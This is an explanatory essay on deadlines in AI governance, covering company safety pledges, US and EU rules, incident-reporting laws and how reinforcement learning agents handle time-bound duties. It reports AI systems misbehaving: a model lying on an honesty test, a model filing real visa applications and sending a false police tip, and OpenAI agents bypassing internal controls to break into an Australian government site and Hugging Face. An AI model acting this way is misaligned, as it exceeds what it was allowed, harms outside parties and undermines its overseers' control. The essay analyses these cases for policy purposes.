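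xAI's three-month deadline, counted from 10 February, fell on 10 May 2025. xAI dated the next version 20 August, 102 days late. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that this version dropped the example thresholds for dangerous abilities. It did set some limits, including a rule that a model could be deployed only if it lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

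xAI paid no penalty for missing its own date, and "we plan to" is weaker than "we will". The date still made the delay easy to report. AI Lab Watch needed only to quote the draft and count the months, which nobody could have done if the draft had promised an update "in due course".

### The undated promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images. The White House announced that the companies were undertaking the commitments "immediately", but the text set no deadlines for completing them. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects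 came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what the sixteen companies had done in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched each company's own public disclosures up to 31 December 2024 for evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 363, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

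The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

- Labelling AI-generated content averaged 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%.
- Public reporting on models averaged 64%.
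- Rewards for outside reports of flaws averaged 34%.
- Protection of model weights came last, at 17% or 23%. The lower figure gives the software company Palantir no marks, as the paper's summary does, and the higher one gives it full marks, as the detailed scores do.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have acted. This matters most for weight security, because a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. Wang and colleagues note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A good score doesn't show that the promise had any effect, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

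Whether companies kept the dated Seoul promise better than the undated White House commitments depends on who was counting. Ten of sixteen companies kept the Seoul promise by one count (63%) and six by another (38%), compared with 53% for the White House commitments. It is more useful to compare the same companies under both, and nine of the original Seoul signatories had also signed the White House commitments.

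| Company | White House indicators met by the end of 2024 (no date) | Seoul framework by March 2025 (dated) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes, before Seoul |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes, before Seoul |
| Google | 77% | Yes, before Seoul |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | Related document only |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes |
| Inflection AI | 37% | No |

The companies that did best on the undated promises also published their frameworks. Nine companies are too few to prove much, and Cohere doesn't fit the pattern, but the table suggests that a company's size, resources and concern for its reputation matter at least as much as whether a promise has a date.

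The type of task matters too. Publishing a framework is a single, visible act that a small policy team can complete without changing a product. Guarding model weights is a standing duty that costs money every day and happens mostly out of sight. Governments find it easier to set a date for the first kind of task, so dated promises may have a better record partly because they are easier to keep. The White House scores support this. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, even without a deadline, because that is also good advertising. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. The share of companies keeping an undated promise thus ranged from all to none, a wider gap than any between the dated and undated groups.

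### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mainly the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

OpenAI's promise gave a percentage and a period but set no amount for each year. The company could have kept it by supplying a quarter of the total each year or all of it in the last year. The percentage also applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of what OpenAI owned as it bought more chips.

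The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Citing people familiar with the work, Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to a fifth and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

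Most people would call this promise broken, although on a strict reading it is not yet due, because the four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI could still claim to be spending the compute on similar research elsewhere. The distant deadline gave the team almost no protection in its first year, when it needed the chips. A promise of a set number of chip-hours each quarter would have let the team show a shortfall by the autumn of 2023. It would also have required OpenAI to publish the figures, or at least show them to someone outside the company.

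### AI tasks for US agencies

US agencies have had AI tasks both with and without deadlines. In their 2023 study, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University looked for public evidence that agencies had carried out 45 legal requirements. The requirements came from two executive orders on AI, issued in 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers could verify the completion of fewer than 40% of them.

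Many of those requirements had deadlines. The 2020 law gave the White House budget office 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies should use AI. The guidance was due in September 2021, but the office issued it in March 2024, about two and a half years late. The 2020 order told agencies to list their uses of AI within 180 days of receiving instructions and every year after that. Lawrence, Cui and Ho found that nearly half of the agencies they examined had published no list, including some known to use machine learning.

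President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had a very different record. It gave agencies well over a hundred tasks, most with deadlines counted in days from the signing. A year later, the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred tasks due by then. The administration was assessing its own work, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, independently checked 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements in 2024 and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them.

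Both sets of tasks included deadlines, so deadlines alone can't explain the difference. The 2023 order was a priority of the sitting president, whose staff followed the tasks closely and regularly announced progress. The president who signed the earlier orders left office within two years of signing them. The White House also wrote the 2023 order, so it could choose dates it expected agencies to meet, and many of the tasks were reports or draft guidelines.

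President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending its continuing duties, including a requirement that companies training the largest models keep the government informed about their safety tests. The reports that agencies had already finished still existed, though his administration could ignore or replace them. An early deadline therefore helps when a policy may not survive the next election, because someone may finish the work before the policy ends.

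Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made 103 recommendations and set few dates. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists many responses from agencies, including model evaluations, new standards and grant programmes. Agencies evidently respond to a plan with few dates while the president who issued it is paying attention. But the list only describes activity, and with so few dates it is hard to say whether any of the work is late.

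### Europe moves its own date

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The rules for the first group, which includes systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, were to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for the second group, AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, were to apply from 2 August 2027. Most of these rules are standing duties, such as managing risks and keeping a person in charge, so the dates mark when the duties begin.

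The European Commission had asked the EU's standards bodies to finish the technical standards that would tell companies in detail how to comply by April 2025, but they did not. The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Companies therefore faced a firm deadline while the standards and guidelines they depended on to meet it were late.

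In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the set start date with one that depended on its own decision. The rules would apply a fixed time after it decided that standards and other help were ready, or on a final date if it never did.

| | Original start | Start proposed in November 2025 | Start agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission's decision, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
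| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the Commission's decision, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027, the hiring rules would have applied from 1 September that year. If it had never done so, they would have applied from 2 December 2027. The proposal set no deadline for the Commission's decision, so without the fixed December date, the start of all the rules would have depended on an open-ended duty.

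The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, rejected the floating start and agreed in May 2026 to make the longstop dates the fixed start. Companies now know when the rules begin, but the rules can no longer start earlier if standards progress well. The delay is the longest that the Commission's proposal would have allowed, 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second.

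A postponement like this has lasting effects because the Act's rules generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A hiring tool first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original date, but it may now stay exempt unless its maker makes such a change.

The date did make delay somewhat harder. The Commission had to publish a proposal and give its reasons for moving it, and two institutions had to vote in public while critics argued against the change. An undated rule can be delayed without any of these steps if nobody acts on it. But the same institutions can also move the new dates, as the US government repeatedly did with the REAL ID deadline.

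### Six companies with dates in December and January

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

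| Date | What each company has promised | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company says who leads the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement appears |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them or the auditor reports on them |
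| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord | The company says whether it met |

This is close to a before-and-after test, since the same companies had the same commitments for nine weeks before dates were added. It is imperfect because the companies helped choose the dates and may have picked ones they were already on track to meet.

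All six companies have a track record on the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were original signatories, Nvidia joined in February 2025, and SpaceX has a record through xAI, which it acquired in early 2026. If they behave as they did under those commitments, most will announce an auditor in the last days of December, and the announcements will vary a lot in substance.

The wording lets companies claim to have kept these promises while acting late or doing little. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January. A company whose committee meets in March can still say that it aimed for January. The roadmap has a deadline, but the dates it sets could be years away. The companies set their own standards, so a company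 can have them in place on time by making them undemanding.

Stan points out that the pledges set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December will have kept its promise, even if the auditor never produces a report.

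## When does the clock start in laws on reporting AI incidents?

Every law that sets a deadline in hours or days for reporting an AI incident counts from when the company learns about the incident, not from when it happens. California allows 15 days from discovery. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, counted roughly from when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. The European Union allows between 2 and 15 days from when a company becomes aware of the incident. A company that learns of an incident late can therefore report it late without breaking the law, and no deadline applies to an event that falls outside a law's definition of an incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of two other organisations, and in both cases the legal definition of an incident mattered more than the reporting deadline.

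### The rules side by side

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for that duty. In the United States, three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and the White House added its own demand in October 2026.

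| Rule | Trigger | Clock start | Time allowed | Follow-up report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider or deployer becomes aware | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report, with no date | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | None stated | "Without undue delay" | None stated | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
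| EU code of practice | The same | The company becomes aware | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | Optional | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
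| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | Optional | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House demand | An incident involving a developer's model | None stated | "Immediately" | None stated | None stated |

The three state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

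1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

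This is a high threshold. If a spy copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be reportable under the first definition, even though these laws are meant partly to guard against weight theft. The California act's whistleblower section has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes weight thefts that cause only property damage. The legislature evidently considered a lower threshold and chose not to use it for reports.

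In all three states, any frontier developer must report incidents, but only a large one can be fined for failing to. A developer is large if its revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The rising penalties in New York and Illinois make it more important to know whether a report that is 25 days late counts as one violation or 25. Another part of the New York law suggests that it counts as one. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contact details and charges $1,000 for each day they fail to, but it sets no daily penalty for incident reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state senate passed, makes the same distinction.

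Only some of these rules are in effect so far. California's law took effect at the start of 2026. New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment moved the law's start from 90 days after signature to 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

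The start date for Article 73 is less clear. The amendments that postponed Europe's high-risk rules came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules were due to apply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new timetable as covering the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, it has applied to high-risk systems since August 2026, but the sections that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, takes the practical view that the reporting duty starts along with the postponed rules, in December 2027 for the first group of systems and August 2028 for the second.

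### Finding out, believing and deciding

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a frontier developer loses control of its agent, which seriously injures someone. All three states require the developer to report this. On 5 March an engineer finds plain evidence in the logs that the agent was responsible. On 12 March investigators confirm that the agent caused the injury. On 20 March the company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident.

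| State | Event that starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The engineer finds the logs | 8 March |
| New York, read strictly | The engineer finds the logs | 8 March |
| New York, read leniently | The lawyers reach their conclusion | 23 March |
| California, if discovery means finding the evidence | The engineer finds the logs | 20 March |
| California, if discovery means confirming the cause | The investigators confirm it | 27 March |
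| California, if discovery means classifying the event | The lawyers reach their conclusion | 4 April |

The earliest and latest dates are 27 days apart. Only 12 of those days come from the difference between the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines, and the other 15 come from what counts as the start of the clock.

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" or specify whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, which favours starting the clock at the earliest date. But a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered a *critical safety incident* until someone has compared the facts with the four definitions, and the developer controls how quickly that happens.

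A developer can also delay discovery by not looking for incidents or by looking badly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and so before the clock would have started under any of these laws. The same article describes another Anthropic model that was meant to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

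Some rules push companies to look for incidents. The code of practice requires its signatories to watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble, and to give users and outsiders a way to report it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The state laws work less directly. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, and must comply with what it has written, so a developer with a vague framework has committed to very little.

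Illinois's wording gives developers the least room to delay the start of the clock. The 72 hours run from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law kept this wording. A developer cannot put off the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident occurred, because a court can ask what a reasonable person would have believed after seeing the same logs. The attorney general would still have to prove what the developer had seen and when, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

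New York's clause gives two starting points for the clock, joined by "or". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that when the governor signed the original bill, she announced an agreement to count 72 hours from the developer's "determination" that an incident had occurred. That would have let a developer choose when the clock started. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), keeps the determination and adds Illinois's test of reasonable belief as an alternative. If a developer may satisfy either, it will choose the determination, which nearly always comes later, and the added test will have no effect. If it must meet both deadlines, the one based on reasonable belief will nearly always come first. The second reading is more plausible, since legislators would have had little reason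 to add words with no effect, but the clause should have said "whichever is earlier".

The same problem has already come up in federal securities law. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it matters to investors. To stop companies from postponing that decision, the rule also requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. This helps, but companies still have no fixed deadline for making the decision that starts the four-day clock.

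Article 73 in Europe sets two deadlines for a provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that a patient received the wrong treatment after its system analysed her scan. If it finds a likely link on 4 March, it must report that day. Otherwise, it must report by 16 March, even if it is still investigating. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days at the latest.

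A provider might still argue that it was aware of an injury but not yet of a serious incident, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system leads to, directly or indirectly. The Commission's draft guidance makes this argument harder to sustain. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reports that the Commission considers an indirect link sufficient, and gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, and its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* invited comments on the draft until 7 November.

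Article 55 sets no fixed deadline. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report relevant information "without undue delay", a phrase as open-ended as the "reasonable time" in Larking's case. Developers that haven't signed the code of practice are held only to that standard. Those that have signed must report within two days of becoming aware that a model has caused, or is reasonably suspected of having caused, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for serious harm to a person's health.

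A company that fears liability has a reason to interpret each of these phrases in the way that gives it the most time. The Commission tries to reduce that fear by stating in its reporting form for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But Hoefer points out that a candid report can still show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when.

### When the alarm sounds twice

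A deadline can also move after the clock has started. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk illustrate the problem of deadline shifting with a fire alarm. Suppose everyone must leave a building within five minutes of the alarm. It sounds at noon and again at 12:04, while people are still inside. If the second alarm replaces the first deadline with a new one, they now have until 12:09. If the alarm keeps sounding every four minutes, people can stay inside without ever missing a deadline.

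In the notation used earlier, the rule is G (*alarm* → F≤5 *out*), which gives each alarm its own deadline, so overwriting the first deadline with the second is a mistake. The first is still 12:05, and the second is 12:09. Somebody who walks out at 12:07 has missed the first deadline, even though they met the second.

An investigation often turns up evidence of an incident in stages. A developer may find suspicious logs, then a second affected system, then signs that the agent had tried before. If each finding restarted the clock, a thorough investigation would keep pushing back the deadline. The state laws each avoid this by tying the deadline to the incident. Each also lets a developer that learns more after its first report file an amended one, so new findings are no reason to delay the first report.

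In two situations, a clock seems to restart but is actually starting for the first time. The first is when new facts make an event reportable. If a developer learns on 1 March that it lost control of an agent, and on 20 March that the agent had injured somebody, California's 15 days begin on 20 March, because before then there was no critical safety incident to discover. The second is a series of break-ins, each of which is a separate incident with its own clock. A developer that groups them as one incident still under investigation wrongly replaces the first deadline with the last.

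Europe's reporting deadlines vary with the severity of the harm, which creates a harder case. Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that its system has seriously harmed a patient, which gives it until 16 March to report. The patient dies on 10 March. The limit for a death is 10 days from awareness of "the serious incident". If that means the original harm, the report is due on 11 March, the day after the death. If it means the death, the report is due on 20 March. If 20 March replaced the original deadline, the death would give the provider four more days to report the harm. The sensible reading is that the harm must still be reported by 16 March at the latest, even if the death creates a further deadline.

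The rules on follow-up reports are weaker than the rules on first reports, and only the code of practice sets dates for updates. Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete report by the deadline and a complete one afterwards, but sets no date for the complete one. The three states make amended reports optional. A developer could file a short, vague report within 72 hours, learn the cause a month later, and have no duty under these reporting clauses to tell the state.

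Article 73 gives a provider another reason to report before it has finished investigating. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, it must notify them before retraining a faulty system to find out what went wrong.

### A demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force told developers to report any incident involving their models "immediately" and to repair the damage fast, according to Hoefer. Within days it chose Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to work out how they should do so. Developers were therefore told to report incidents before there was a reporting form or an office to receive it.

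The task force's demand for disclosure "immediately" doesn't state when the clock starts, and a company can disclose something only after deciding that it knows about it, so the demand is not necessarily stricter than a 72-hour deadline. It also has no evident legal force. In mid-September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A task force cannot create such a duty by announcing it. The administration can still press companies in other ways, and a developer that wants government contracts has good reason to comply.

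The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. These are much more precise, and they contain the broadest definition of a reportable event in the United States. Under these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and that weakens its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one.

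California, New York and Illinois can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for their own incident reporting rules, if its standards are at least substantially equivalent and it meets certain other conditions. A developer that opts in breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. A federal guidance document that specified who must receive a report and within how many hours could therefore become enforceable, at least against the developers that chose it, but one that only demanded immediate disclosure would give the states little to designate.

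### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. After being refused some information, the agent found an unauthorised way to reach it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Nobody had told it to do this. The government said that no personal information was accessed, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive".

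On 10 September, 84 days after the entry, OpenAI emailed a government department's general address to report the weakness its agent had found. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. Two days later, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public. He complained that notice had taken "way too long" and that the way it was given was unacceptable. The government closed the portal, moved the data, and announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had noticed nothing.

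The 84 days include the time before OpenAI knew and the time it then took to act, but only the second period counts under any of the laws that set a deadline. OpenAI said it had found the problem by reviewing its models' activity involving several Australian departments, but Fortune's account doesn't give the date of that discovery. Under a 15-day rule like California's, the notice emailed on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had discovered the entry on or after 26 August. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, OpenAI would have had to discover it on or after 7 September.

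Under the laws that set deadlines, an unfinished investigation doesn't excuse a late report. Article 73 expressly permits an incomplete first report, and the American states require little more than the date, a short description, and the reason the event qualifies. A company may still want to finish investigating before it tells a foreign government that it has broken into a public website, because an early notice may be wrong and may alarm people about something minor. But Australia also had a practical need to know early. Until 10 September, it was running a website with a vulnerability that OpenAI's agent had already used and anyone else could have found.

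Even so, probably none of these laws required earlier notice:

- **California** was the only one of the three states whose law was in force. The entry killed and injured nobody, involved no theft of weights and caused nothing close to $1 billion of damage. The agent got around the website's controls, whereas the fourth definition concerns a model that deceives its own developer.
- **Article 73** did not yet cover any systems in practice, and its reports go to the EU country where an incident occurs.
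- **Article 55 and the code** come closest, because OpenAI has signed the code and the entry was a cybersecurity breach. Whether it was a *serious* one is doubtful, given what the portal held.
- **Data-breach laws** in all 50 US states concern personal information, and the portal contained only totals.

Who receives the report is a separate problem. A report to California would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and one under Article 55 to the EU's AI Office in Brussels. Neither rule would have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. These laws are meant to inform the model developer's regulator, so the owner of the damaged system finds out only if the regulator or the developer chooses to tell them. The 24-hour clauses in the three states are a partial exception because they require a warning to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, but they apply only when lives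 are at risk.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. This was more serious than the incident in Australia, and Hugging Face is central to the AI industry.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the break-in. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, received no mandatory report because officials there said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI.

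The definitions explain most of the difference. The EU's code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which covers a break-in at another company even if no one is hurt. Three of California's four definitions require actual harm, and two of those require death or injury. The fourth comes closest because the agents did get past OpenAI's controls. But it also requires that they used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether either condition was met, and the developer makes the first judgment.

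New York and Illinois have cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but kept California's definition almost word for word. If the same break-in happened in February 2027, the shorter deadlines would not apply, because it would fall outside that definition. A legislature that wants to hear about such events sooner would have to change the definition.

GovAI argues that the thresholds are too high in general. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were broken into and voluntary disclosures by developers, even though several governments already had reporting rules. On its own, this is weaker evidence than it appears. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will not publish even an anonymised summary until 2027, so the public would not have heard about a report even if a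 developer had filed one. The officials' statement about Hugging Face is much stronger evidence, because the incident is known and so is the officials' answer.

The brief recommends that governments require reports of near misses, and of incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, which the EU does not require even when a developer reports. Notifying Brussels did not oblige OpenAI to let outsiders examine what had happened or to share the lessons routinely with other developers. Other recommendations would affect when the clock starts. Developers would discover incidents sooner if they had to preserve specified records and could trace an action to the agent responsible. GovAI also proposes pilot schemes that would protect companies from some of the consequences of early, candid reports, giving them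 less reason to delay a "determination". Members of Congress have introduced a bill with similar aims, which covers behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

Lower thresholds have drawbacks. Agents under test constantly do unexpected things, and if each one required a report within 72 hours, the few officials who read the reports could miss an important one. Developers might also look less carefully for incidents, since every clock in these laws starts only once they find something. But the Hugging Face break-in was clearly serious, because the agents had left their test environment and entered another company's systems. A threshold that excludes such a case is too high to give a government early warning.

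## Can AI agents keep duties that run over time?

AI agents can keep some duties that run over time, but not reliably, and they do better when something external tracks the time. When researchers asked two leading models to work for a set period, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. For agents that learn by trial and error, a learning method can guarantee good results for a rule that ends on a fixed date, but no method can do so in every environment for a rule that must be met "eventually" or "always".

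### What discounting does to "eventually"

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act, giving it numerical rewards, and adjusting its behaviour to increase them. The agent usually aims for the largest discounted total, in which the reward at step *t* is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. Discounting stopped the button-pressing agent from waiting forever, but it also changes the agent's objective.

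Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for filing a report, and γ is 0.99. Filing at step 100 is worth 0.37, and filing at step 1,000 is worth 0.00004, though both satisfy F *report* equally well. Now suppose the agent can choose between two plans. Under the first, it is certain to file at step 100. Under the second, it has an even chance of filing at step 10 and otherwise never files. The first plan guarantees that a report eventually arrives, but the agent prefers the second because half of 0.90 is 0.45, which is more than 0.37.

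Penalties shrink in the same way. Suppose filing takes 1 unit of effort, and missing a deadline at step 100 brings a penalty of 2 units. At step 0, filing immediately counts as 1, missing the deadline as 0.73, and filing at step 99 as 0.37, so the agent files at the last moment. Unlike a person with present bias, it planned this from the start and will stick to the plan, but it has no time to spare if the report takes longer than expected. Without a deadline, the penalty never arrives, so the agent never files.

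Discounting makes later violations of a standing duty count for less. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) proves that the best policy under its training method minimises the discounted number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, one violation now counts as 1, while two at step 100 count as 0.73 together, so the agent would choose the two later violations. For tasks that have an end, the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) recommends leaving violations undiscounted, so that later ones count in full.

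### Which rules an agent can learn

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines which temporal rules an agent can learn with the usual guarantee. The designer picks a margin of error and a level of confidence. After a limited amount of practice, the agent must perform within that margin of the best possible behaviour, with that confidence. The amount of practice may depend on the number of states and actions, but not on unknown probabilities in the environment.

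The main example is like a choice between two buttons. One occasionally sends a report, and the other occasionally destroys it for good. Each press has the same probability *p* of having an effect. The agent knows neither *p* nor which button is which, but it can practise before it has to choose.

Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each press of the right one has a probability *p* > 0 of sending a report. Under the rule "send the report eventually", an agent that keeps pressing the right button is certain to succeed, however small *p* is, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button is certain to fail. Under the rule "send the report within 10 presses", even an agent that presses the right button every time may fail. If the agent sees no effect while practising, it can only guess which button is right. The chance of seeing an effect in *N* presses is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so for any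 amount of practice, some *p* is small enough that the agent will probably learn nothing. To have a 90% chance of choosing the right button, it needs at least log(0.2)/log(1 − *p*) practice presses.

A wrong guess matters less under the second rule, because if *p* is tiny, even the right button will rarely work within 10 presses.

| Chance that a press has an effect | Practice presses needed for 90% confidence, "eventually" | Chance of success lost by a wrong guess, "eventually" | Chance of success lost by a wrong guess, "within 10 presses" |
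|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | At least 16 | 100% | 65% |
| 1% | At least 161 | 100% | 9.6% |
| 0.01% | At least 16,094 | 100% | 0.1% |

Yang and colleagues proved that this holds generally. An agent can learn a rule with the guarantee if, and only if, there is a fixed number of steps after which every possible record shows whether the agent kept the rule. That excludes both F *report* and G *secure*. A monitor can work with G *secure* because any breach appears in a finite record, but a learner also needs a fixed step after which no breach can occur, as in "keep the weights secure for 100 steps."

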